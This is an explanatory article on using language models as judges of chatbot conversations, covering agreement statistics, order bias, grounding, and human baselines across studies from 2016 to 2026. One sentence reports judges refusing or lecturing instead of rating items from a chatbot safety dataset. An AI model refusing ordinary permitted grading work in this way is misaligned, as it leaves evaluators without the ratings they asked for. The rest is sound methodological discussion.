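# Language models as judges of open-ended dialogue: agreement with human raters and errors when the judge lacks the facts

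## How a language model grades a conversation

Chatbot developers often use one large language model, the judge, to grade another model, the candidate, on its conversations with users. The judge is given instructions and either one transcript to score or two to choose between. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human grading is slow and expensive, and developers now rely on it to score training data and to decide whether a new model is ready for release (Tang, Liu and colleagues, *RankJudge*, 2026). A judge's grades are useful only if they resemble those of competent people, which researchers check with measures such as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

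Open-ended dialogue is conversation in which many different replies would be acceptable. This is what makes it hard to grade by machine. Researchers used to score chatbots with metrics from machine translation and summarisation, chiefly BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that a reply shares with a model answer. In its most common form BLEU takes the proportions of the reply's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the model answer (P1 to P4) and multiplies their geometric mean by a penalty b for short replies:

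BLEU = b × (P1 × P2 × P3 × P4)^(1/4)

The score is zero if any of the proportions is zero. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a film. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. The chatbot accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out. Both replies are good, but they have no words in common, so the chatbot scores 0.

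Metrics that score a reply by its word overlap with a human reply often agree poorly with human raters. On Twitter conversations, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.34 for BLEU and 0.12 for ROUGE, where 1 would mean that the metric and the raters put the replies in the same order. On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the metrics had a correlation distinguishable from zero. The raters were consistent, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two randomly chosen halves of the group. Averaging scores over many replies does not solve the problem. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) compared average scores for three dialogue systems and for human writers, and word overlap did not reproduce the raters' ranking of the four. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) argues that a metric should rate a reply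 by how well it fits the conversation, regardless of its similarity to a human reply, which a language model can attempt to do.

### One grading call

In an invented conversation, a user tells a travel website's assistant that they are taking a car on a small ferry company's 22:00 sailing, and asks how late they can arrive. The assistant replies that car check-in closes 30 minutes before departure, so they should arrive by 21:30, and adds that queues can be long on Fridays. The user then asks what to pack for a night crossing and gets a sensible list. In fact, the company closes car check-in 60 minutes before departure, so a user who arrives at 21:30 will miss the sailing.

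To grade a conversation, a program pastes the transcript into a template and sends the result to the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes such templates for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn test questions. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to grade only correctness. The original template first instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, then lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria.

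The judge needs the complete transcript. Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns in separate prompts, and the judge had trouble locating what the assistant had written earlier. Showing the judge the whole conversation and telling it to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem. In the ferry case, a judge shown only the packing list could not tell that the user was travelling by car.

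A judge can also grade one criterion at a time. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked a judge nine questions about each dialogue, on topics such as naturalness, conciseness and the quality of citations. They used a separate call for each question so that one answer would not influence the next. The ninth question was how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters answered the same questions but used that scale quite differently from one another, so a judge cannot match all of them with a single number.

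Some templates also have a slot for a reference answer, which the judge should treat as correct, or for source material. In this example, the source material would be the ferry company's check-in page.

The judge then writes its reasoning, followed by its verdict. In their template, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to give a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. A language model generates text from left to right, so the explanation becomes part of the input for the rating, and a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the rating. The explanation also costs money. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested a newer kind of judge, the "typed decision model", which returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. The median language model judge of 2026 cost 37 times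 as much as a typed decision model, mostly because of the text it wrote.

A program extracts the rating from the brackets, so the judge has to keep to the format. Krumdick and colleagues had to drop one small model as a judge because it could not do this. They also ran each judgment five times and took the majority verdict, since a judge's output can vary between identical calls.

The last step is to average the ratings. On MT-Bench, a system's score is the mean of 160 ratings, one for each turn of 80 two-turn questions. If the ferry reply deserved a 2 but received a 9, the system's score would rise by only 0.04 points. Random errors in both directions would largely cancel, but if the judge always overrates fluent wrong answers, the average favours the system that gives them most often.

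### Scoring one conversation or comparing two

The call just described is pointwise grading, in which the judge scores one conversation by itself. In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two conversations, A and B, and the judge names the better one or declares a tie. A system's score is then its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

Zheng and colleagues expected pairwise grading to pick up small differences that absolute scores would miss, and they expected those scores to shift more than pairwise results when a developer switches judge models. But the number of calls that pairwise grading needs grows quickly with the number of systems. For every question, n systems make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 systems make 15 pairs and 20 systems make 190.

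For long conversations, comparing two at a time may not be much more accurate than scoring each one separately. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, most longer than 25 minutes, which the speakers had rated. In telling a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one, the best pairwise judge was right 91.0% of the time. The same model reached 90.3% when it scored each conversation separately and the researchers compared the scores. Always choosing the longer transcript gave 83.2%. These figures may not carry over to chatbot conversations or the strongest judges, because the study used conversations between people and fairly small models as judges. But two full transcripts are a lot to fit into one prompt for any model.

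When a judge compares a pair of conversations, its verdict can also depend on which one comes first. Two of the judges that Züfle and colleagues tested picked the first one about 90% of the time. The usual remedy is to run every pair twice, once in each order. A conversation wins if the judge prefers it both times, and the pair counts as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Running each pair only once, in a random order, takes less computation and lets the effect average out over many pairs.

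In 2026, the effect of answer order depends on the judge and the pair of answers. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with the same model, and GPT-4, the most consistent judge of 2023, gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that the effect has nearly disappeared in recent models. Swapping two single answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than simply repeating the comparison, compared with 37 and 21 more for two judges from 2024. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues found that swapping the order still changed 24% to 53% of verdicts. Their judges were mostly older models and could not declare a tie, and the summaries were nearly equal in length and very similar in content. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position determines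 the verdict when little else separates the summaries. Adding an "Equal" option and having the judge reflect on each criterion before choosing reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict flips with the order of the answers loses little information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of single answers where the better one was known. When the verdict flipped, the judges' verdict in the original order had been right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the verdict held, they were right 60% to 69% of the time. Stable verdicts were therefore still wrong 31% to 40% of the time, and running both orders can't correct a judge that picks the answer with the wrong check-in time in either position.

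### What the transcript does not contain

A reader can judge the tone and coherence of a conversation from the transcript, but needs outside facts to judge whether it is correct. In the ferry conversation, a reader can see that the assistant was polite, that it answered the question and that the packing list suits a night crossing, but would have to look up when check-in closes.

The seven kinds of flaw that Tang and colleagues planted in synthetic multi-turn conversations divide the same way. Five are visible in the text: the assistant contradicts itself, gives a muddled answer, hedges instead of getting to the point, forgets an earlier instruction, or answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. The other two can be detected only with the document behind the conversation: the assistant invents an answer that the document does not support, or refuses to answer although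 the document has the information. The division is not perfectly sharp. If the assistant had later told the ferry passenger to arrive an hour ahead, a judge could flag the contradiction but could not determine which time was right.

A single overall rating doesn't separate manners from factual accuracy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that theirs combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number, so a 9 for the ferry conversation might be a fair grade for its manners but not for its facts. Answers in open-ended dialogue can still be wrong. MT-Bench includes mathematics problems with one correct answer as well as a request for a travel blog post, which has many good ones.

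How well a judge can assess correctness depends on what its prompt contains. An ungrounded judge's prompt contains the instructions, the criteria and the transcript. A grounded judge's prompt also includes something to check the facts against, such as a reference answer, a source text, search results or tool output. For the ferry conversation, both prompts include the assistant's statement that check-in closes 30 minutes before departure, but only the grounded judge's prompt includes the company's page, which gives the correct time as 60 minutes.

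An ungrounded judge can still draw on its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can recall from training without looking anything up. That might be enough for a question about the capital of Australia, but probably not for one about a small ferry company. Suppose the company moved its deadline from 30 minutes to 60 last month. A transcript from before the change and one from after it could be identical word for word, with the reply right in the first and wrong in the second. However skilled the ungrounded judge was at grading, it couldn't tell them apart, because its input would be the same both times.

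Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, distinguish "blind" from "informed" judges and give a real case, which comes from a single retrieval question rather than a dialogue. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. The blind judge, which saw only the reply, found no error in three separate runs, understandably, since the reply reads like a careful refusal to guess. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply and pointed to a passage with a price range per square foot.

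Kumar and colleagues also observe that general-purpose judges usually get the user's prompt and the answer, and only sometimes a reference or a rubric (a written list of criteria). Standard templates have no place for the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the assistant, or for the tools the assistant called. If the travel website had told its assistant never to quote check-in times without a link, a judge using such a template could not detect that the reply broke this rule.

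### Three things called hallucination

People use "hallucination" for three different errors. The first is a false statement by the candidate, such as the assistant's claim about the 30 minutes. The second is over-acceptance, when the judge marks such a reply as correct. The usual measure of over-acceptance is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as correct. The third is judge hallucination, when the judge supports its verdict with a statement that is false or absent from its material. For example, the judge might write that the company's website confirms the 30-minute rule when its prompt includes no website, or fault the assistant for not mentioning Friday queues when the assistant did mention them.

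A judge can accept a wrong answer without inventing any facts, simply by calling it "clear, accurate and helpful". Zheng and colleagues report a case in which two assistants both got a simple logic puzzle about fruit prices wrong, and GPT-4, as the judge, called both answers accurate. In another of their cases, the judge hallucinated. The question asked for the total price of some books, and the assistants answered $115 and $295. The right answer was $280. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but wrote that they came to $295 and declared that answer correct. It solved both problems when asked them separately. Both cases are single questions from 2023, and current models are much better at arithmetic, but they show that a judge can wrongly grade a problem it is able to solve when the prompt contains a wrong answer.

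A judge can also hallucinate and still reach the correct verdict, and counting correct verdicts does not detect these cases. Tang and colleagues therefore give a judge credit only if it names the better conversation, the turn where the other one went wrong, and the kind of flaw.

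## How agreement between a judge and human raters is measured

To test a judge, researchers compare its grades with human grades for some of the same conversations. They can measure agreement with several statistics, and a judge that does well on one may do badly on another. A developer looking for bad conversations in a log needs a judge that is right about individual conversations, but a developer choosing between two chatbots only needs a judge that ranks the better one first.

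### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of conversations that the judge and the human grade identically. It is a simple measure but hard to interpret, because two raters who call nearly everything good will match most of the time, even if neither reads the conversations.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, then

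κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe, the agreement expected by chance, is the share of conversations that the judge called good times the share that the human called good, plus the same product for bad. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals Pe, and negative when it is below Pe.

Suppose a human and a judge grade two samples of 100 dialogues:

| Sample | Both say good | Both say bad | Only the human says good | Only the judge says good | Percent agreement | Kappa |
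|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 88 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 90% | 0.23 |
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |

In the lopsided sample, the human calls 92 dialogues good and the judge 94, so chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.94 + 0.08 × 0.06, or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. In the balanced sample, both raters call half the dialogues good, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

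The human rated 8 dialogues in the lopsided sample as bad, and the judge identified only 2 of them. A judge that rated every dialogue as good would have agreed with the human 92% of the time, more often than the real judge did, but its kappa would have been 0. In the balanced sample, the judge identified 45 of the 50 bad dialogues.

When one grade is rare, a few judgments can also change kappa a lot. If the judge had caught 6 of the 8 bad dialogues instead of 2, and everything else had stayed the same, kappa would have risen from 0.23 to 0.63. That change in four of the 100 dialogues would have raised agreement from "fair" to "substantial" on the scale commonly used to describe kappa.

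Some researchers prefer Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) explain in *Judging the Judges* that they switched because kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each grade. Kappa therefore doesn't fully penalize a judge for being more generous than the humans, although a test should detect that difference. Scott's pi assumes that both raters give grades in the same proportions, estimated from their combined grades. If the human passes 50 dialogues out of 100, and the judge passes the same 50 and 20 more, kappa is 0.60 and pi is 0.58. The gap shrinks as agreement rises, so the choice seldom changes a conclusion.

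Percent agreement can make a judge look more reliable than Scott's pi does, because pi corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Thakur and colleagues tested thirteen judges, eleven language models and two simple string-matching rules, on answers to 400 trivia questions. The judges had reference answers and only had to mark each answer correct or incorrect, which is much easier than grading dialogue. Percent agreement with humans was high for almost all of them. Llama 3 8B, a small model, agreed with the humans on more than 80% of answers, but its pi was only 0.59. Some judges with high percent agreement gave the models they graded scores 10 to 20 points away from the human scores, while judges with a pi above 0.80 were mostly within 5 points.

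### Ratings on a scale

Dialogue judges often give ratings from 1 to 5 instead of a plain pass or fail. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered ratings and penalises each disagreement by its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two ratings, so the penalty for ratings of 1 and 5 is 16 times the penalty for ratings of 4 and 5.

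Weighted kappa has the same problem with lopsided samples. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chatbots that give emotional support over many sessions and have to remember what the user told them earlier. GPT-4o rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 on memory, personalisation and emotional support, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings on 30 dialogue examples. For a chatbot that could look up relevant earlier sessions, the ratings were identical 86.7% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.19. When the same chatbot received the user's whole history instead, the ratings were identical only 70% of the time, yet weighted kappa was 0.57.

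Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a ceiling effect, because the human ratings for that chatbot were clustered at the top of the scale. They consider exact agreement the better measure here and conclude that the judge captures meaningful distinctions. The ceiling effect is a good reason not to call the judge bad because of the low kappa. But when almost every dialogue deserves a top rating, a judge can match the humans by rating everything highly, so the high exact agreement is weak evidence that it would notice a poor dialogue.

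Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a group of raters grades the same items. Like weighted kappa, it is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits collections such as MT-Bench, where the number of people who rated each conversation varies.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that alpha, which was designed for human raters, makes assumptions that fit language-model judges poorly. Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, but a test of a judge uses the human ratings as the standard. Human mistakes are also often random, so they show up as disagreement when several people grade the same item. A language model tends to make the same mistake every time, and agreement statistics were not designed to detect that.

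Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of conversations matches the human raters' ordering. Spearman's coefficient converts both sets of ratings to ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's coefficient compares the number of conversation pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. They suit continuous scores better than ratings on a short scale, because a short scale produces ties. If a judge rates 100 conversations from 1 to 5, at least 20 will share a rating. Elangovan and colleagues note that statisticians dispute how well these coefficients work when there are so many ties.

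### Why a generous judge can have a high correlation

A correlation is not affected by a constant difference between two raters. Suppose a human rates five dialogues 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although the judge rates every dialogue one point higher than the human does. If a dialogue needs a 4 to pass, the human passes one and the judge passes three.

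Tests of real judges show the same gap. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 language models graded 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers. Three trained annotators graded the same answers, also on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. One of the six source datasets contains conversational questions, but the study tested only the grading of single answers, not whole dialogues. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of these also passed a second test, which used kappa to check whether a judge agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. GPT-4o passed only the first test, with a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73.

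A judge that gives higher scores than human raters do can still be useful for ranking chatbots. If it adds 10 points to every chatbot's score, the order does not change. System-level ranking accuracy measures agreement on this order. It is the share of chatbot pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order, based on each chatbot's average rating.

In a study by Thakur and colleagues, for example, the judge Mistral 7B had a pi of only 0.66 and scored all nine tested models 5 to 18 points higher than the humans did. Yet it put 33 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the humans, and its rank correlation, averaged over random subsets of the models, was 0.98. GPT-4 Turbo had a much higher pi, 0.87, but the same rank correlation. One of the string-matching rules, which accepts an answer only if it contains the exact words of a reference answer, had a rank correlation of 0.99,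 even though it scored every model 10 to 22 points too low.

These rankings were fairly easy because the human scores ranged from 56% to 92%. A judge's bias leaves the order intact only if it is about equal for every system. Mistral 7B overrated Llama 2 13B by 18 points, which lifted it above two models that the humans had scored higher. Mistral 7B also reversed two models whose human scores were only half a point apart. Developers often compare two versions of the same chatbot, and the true difference between them may be just as small.

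Thakur and colleagues also estimated how often each judge marks an answer "correct" when it is guessing. They modelled a judge as grading correctly with some probability and otherwise guessing. Under this model, Llama 2 70B graded correctly 66% of the time and guessed "correct" in 99% of the remaining cases, so it would accept about a third of wrong answers, even with the reference answer in its prompt. GPT-4 Turbo graded correctly 87% of the time and guessed "correct" in 69% of the remaining cases, so it would accept about 9% of wrong answers.

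### The human baseline

A kappa of 0.60 might be poor or as good as anyone could do, depending on the human baseline, which is how well people agree with one another on the same items. In the study by Han and colleagues, the average kappa between two annotators was 0.80, so a judge with 0.60 would have been clearly worse than a person. On a matter of taste, such as whether a reply is warm enough, two people might reach only 0.40.

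Han and colleagues used the agreement between annotators to test whether a judge was human-like. They averaged the judge's kappas with the three annotators, then calculated how many standard deviations this average was from the mean kappa between annotators. A judge within one standard deviation passed. Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers, and a judge near the threshold could easily pass or fail by chance.

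Four judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, by over one standard deviation. Han and colleagues leave open whether such judges are more reliable than people or are oversimplifying. A judge can also get this result by staying near the middle of human opinion, without being better at the task. Suppose three people rate a dialogue 3, 4 and 5, and the judge rates it 4. No two people give the same rating, but the judge matches one of them and is only a point away from the other two.

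The comparison favors the judge even more when researchers first combine the human ratings into one label, such as the median or the majority vote. In the example, the pooled label is 4, so the judge appears to be exactly right. Pooling removes much of the noise in individual ratings, which gives the judge an advantage if researchers compare it with the pooled label but compare people only with other individuals.

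Elangovan and colleagues showed how this can mislead by sorting items according to how much the human raters agreed. In their main example, raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. Across all items, alpha was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between the judge and the human majority, so the judge looked slightly better than a person. On the items where all the humans agreed, the judge's alpha was only 0.83, against 1.00 for the humans. Its advantage came from disputed items, and on the most disputed, the humans' alpha was 0.04 and the judge's was 0.37. Elangovan and colleagues report the same pattern for people's preferences between MT-Bench conversations.

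When two people disagree about whether a dialogue is good or bad, a third verdict must match one of them, even if it is a random guess. A sample with many such disagreements therefore makes a weak judge look comparable to a human.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, built a fairer baseline by comparing each human rater with the median of the others, just as the judge is compared with a pooled label. They used human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program), but no ratings of dialogues.

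One criterion for commit messages was how well the message explained the reason for the change. Over all 400 messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.75, compared with 0.69 among the six human raters, so GPT-4 seemed to beat them. The held-out human reached 0.78. On the half of the messages where the raters disagreed most, the difference was larger:

| Comparison on the most disputed commit messages | Alpha |
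|---|---|
| Human raters with one another | 0.40 |
| Held-out human with the median of the others | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 |

GPT-4's apparent lead of 0.23 over the humans shrank to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, against the held-out human. The lead fell to 0.03 when He and colleagues used one group of raters to pick the disputed messages and another to measure agreement.

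The separate groups matter because choosing items on which certain people disagree guarantees that those people will have low agreement. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo kept a large lead even over the held-out human. But when He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed, the human had a lead of about the same size. Choosing unanimous items has the opposite effect, because human agreement on them is perfect by definition. When He and colleagues corrected for this on the commit messages, human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 on one criterion and 0.76 on the other, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse.

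In nearly all the comparisons over complete sets of items, the more recent models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with human raters less than the held-out human did. They were also not consistently better than the older judges. This result may not hold for dialogue, but it is a reason to check a new judge against human raters instead of assuming that a stronger model agrees with them more.

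For cases that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which a random scorer gets 0 and a human rater gets 1. It measures how far the judge's rating is from each individual human rating and gives more weight to items on which people agree. On a scale from 1 to 5 where every rating is equally common, an item that three people all rate 5 has a weight of 2, and one that they rate 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. GPT-4 scored 0.87 when judging explanations of the reason for a change and 0.75 when judging descriptions of the change itself.

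A baseline also depends on which people do the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. Larger versions of the judge agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowdworkers.

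Narayanan does not establish why the two groups differed. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, so the procedures differed as well as the people. The crowdworkers' ratings showed no detectable difference between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so they are a poor standard for ranking systems, however consistent they were. Anyone who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to say who the humans were and what instructions they followed.

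### Consistency is not accuracy

Human labels are expensive, so some developers measure whether a judge is consistent and take that as evidence that it is accurate. The simplest check is to run the same prompt several times. This reveals random variation in the judge's output but not errors it makes every time. For example, a judge that wrongly treats 30 minutes before departure as a ferry company's check-in deadline may accept that answer in every run.

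Other checks come from classical test theory, the branch of statistics that studies the reliability of exams. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined one called KR-20. It applies to a checklist of yes-or-no items and measures whether answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others. For K items,

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

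Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might or might not contain. Because Zhu had constructed the answers, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, and 180 of its outputs were usable. Its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.52, the same as the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would have got the same result, so this value does not show that the judge was unreliable.

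KR-20 depends more on the answers than on the judge. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for very similar answers to 0.68 for very different ones. A judge's mistakes can even raise KR-20 if several fall on the same answer, because they make the checklist items appear correlated.

Two other statistics from the same field, the dependability index (0.60) and Livingston–Lewis accuracy (0.81), underestimated the judge. When an answer needed five of the ten points to pass, the judge made the correct decision 93% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have scored below 1 on both statistics, because they count the choice of checklist items as a source of error.

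Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed which kinds of errors it made and where, which none of these statistics could show. The judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals, but almost all its errors were in the same direction. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A developer could use these two error rates to correct the average score. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a developer would also know which lines to rewrite first.

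## Agreement with human raters on conversational quality

Studies of conversational quality report that language model judges agree with human raters anywhere from almost not at all to about as much as the raters agree with one another. The best-known figure, "over 80%", comes from the June 2023 study in which Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench. It is GPT-4's rate of agreement with people when judging chatbots that are now obsolete, and it excludes ties.

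### Where "over 80%" comes from

Six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant, answered MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of these conversations. Each covered at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared every pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped with the order counted as a tie. Its prompt contained no worked examples.

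In this study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, whether or not ties were included. Agreement is the probability that two raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person agreed 85% of the time excluding ties and 66% including them, while two randomly chosen people agreed 81% and 63% of the time. On the second turn, GPT-4's figures were the same and the human figures were 82% and 67%.

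The 85% figure should be reported as excluding ties, because about 36% of the first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and people involved one. Excluding ties also raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%. With a correction for guessing like the one kappa uses, GPT-4 achieved 0.70 of the possible agreement beyond chance without ties and 0.49 with them.

Removing ties can make an unreliable judge look good. Chatbot Arena is a website where users talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the better one. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on about 3,000 of these votes, each on a single exchange. Without ties, the judges scored about the same, with GPT-4 matching the users 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 often contradicted themselves when the order of the answers was swapped.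 On pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time, and GPT-3.5 46%. Each contradiction counted as a tie, so removing ties also removed much of the evidence that these two judges were unreliable.

GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this small lead to GPT-4's closeness to the majority view, and it does not mean that GPT-4 judged better than a person. If nine people in ten prefer conversation A, two random people agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with 90% of people. Depending on how the disagreements are spread across questions, a judge that always followed the majority would score between 81% and 89% here, a range that includes GPT-4's 85%.

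The mix of chatbots also raised the figure, because GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on pairs of chatbots with similar win rates and almost 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs. In one published example of an unequal pair, a user asked for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated a phrase about increasing the money supply, while Vicuna-13B wrote three readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-13B, as almost anyone would. It also called the answer "relevant and accurate", although Vicuna-13B had written that the purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

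When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. The raters considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from hasty or borderline human votes. But the raters saw an argument for only one side, so some of them may have been persuaded to give up a sound vote.

### A wider test on 20 datasets

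A result from one benchmark is weak evidence about other tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. Eleven language models rated the same items. Where possible, they received the same instructions as the human raters, plus a line telling them not to explain their answer. Letting the models reason first, adding examples or rewording the prompt did not consistently improve agreement with the human ratings.

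Agreement varied far more between datasets than between the better judges. GPT-4o, which did best overall, had a kappa of 0.84 with human raters on one test of instruction following. On DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, its kappa was as low as −0.24, meaning it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to the models' guardrails, which can lead them to refuse or lecture instead of rating. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28 across all the datasets with categorical ratings, and its rank correlation averaged 0.50 across those with graded ratings.

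Four of the datasets concern ordinary conversation, including Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, and DailyDialog, a set of written ones. For Switchboard, raters judged how plausible it was that the last reply belonged to the dialogue. In one example, a speaker mentions playing ball through four years of college, and the other person replies that they also like *The Cosby Show*. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on Switchboard and 0.69 on DailyDialog, compared with human baselines of 0.80 and 0.79.

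In the other two datasets, Topical Chat and Persona Chat, people rated replies by older chatbots for several qualities. GPT-4o's average correlation was 0.26 on Topical Chat and 0.22 on Persona Chat, against human baselines of 0.56 and 0.61. Most of the judges' correlations on these two datasets were too weak to distinguish from zero. The human baselines compare one person's ratings with the pooled ratings of all the raters. This inflates the baselines if the pool includes that person's own ratings, but is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

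An average over several qualities can hide large differences between them. On the two Persona Chat qualities that people rated by category, Mixtral-8x22B had an average kappa of 0.58, more than twice GPT-4o's, with a standard deviation of 0.59. With only two qualities, the individual kappas must have been about 1.0 and 0.16, so the judge agreed almost perfectly with people on one quality and hardly at all on the other.

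### Dialogue studies from 2026

Newer studies use newer models as judges and grade whole conversations, often between a chatbot and a simulated user. Most measure agreement to justify using a judge in a benchmark, so the human comparison is small and the researchers have a stake in finding high agreement.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest agreement between a language model and human raters in *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*. They had speech models talk to each other for a minute in assigned roles, such as doctor and patient. In some scenarios they told one partner to digress, such as a neighbour who keeps returning to the story of an escaped dog while a cook explains how to rescue a split sauce. Claude Opus 5 read the transcript and judged whether a model had played its assigned role, answering yes, partly or no. Five experts answered the same question after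 watching a video of the conversation with sound and subtitles. The comparison covered 140 ratings from 100 conversations.

If "yes" and "partly" count as one answer, Opus 5 matched the experts' majority verdict 89.3% of the time, while the experts matched one another 77% to 88% of the time. In the full set of conversations, Opus 5 found the models in role only about 59% of the time. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore have done much worse, so lopsided labels do not explain the high agreement.

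Opus 5 was probably only about as good as one expert here, because comparing a judge with a pooled verdict favours the judge. If two experts agree 83% of the time, near the middle of the reported range, and make independent mistakes at the same rate, each would match the majority about 91% of the time. The three-way answers also agreed less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.74, because Opus 5 answered "partly" more often than the experts did. Whether a speaker stays in role is also a much narrower question than whether a conversation is good.

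*MultiTalk* (2026) reports even higher agreement on a harder task. A speech model replaces one participant in a recorded meeting or group conversation that lasts 32.6 minutes on average. A program inserts what the model said into the transcript, and the judge rates the contribution on qualities such as clarity, relevance, keeping track of who said what, and handling disagreement. The researchers compared two judges with human raters on 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models. The rank correlation between the judge's final scores and the human scores was 0.90 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.85 for Qwen3.5 27B. The comparison has no human baseline.

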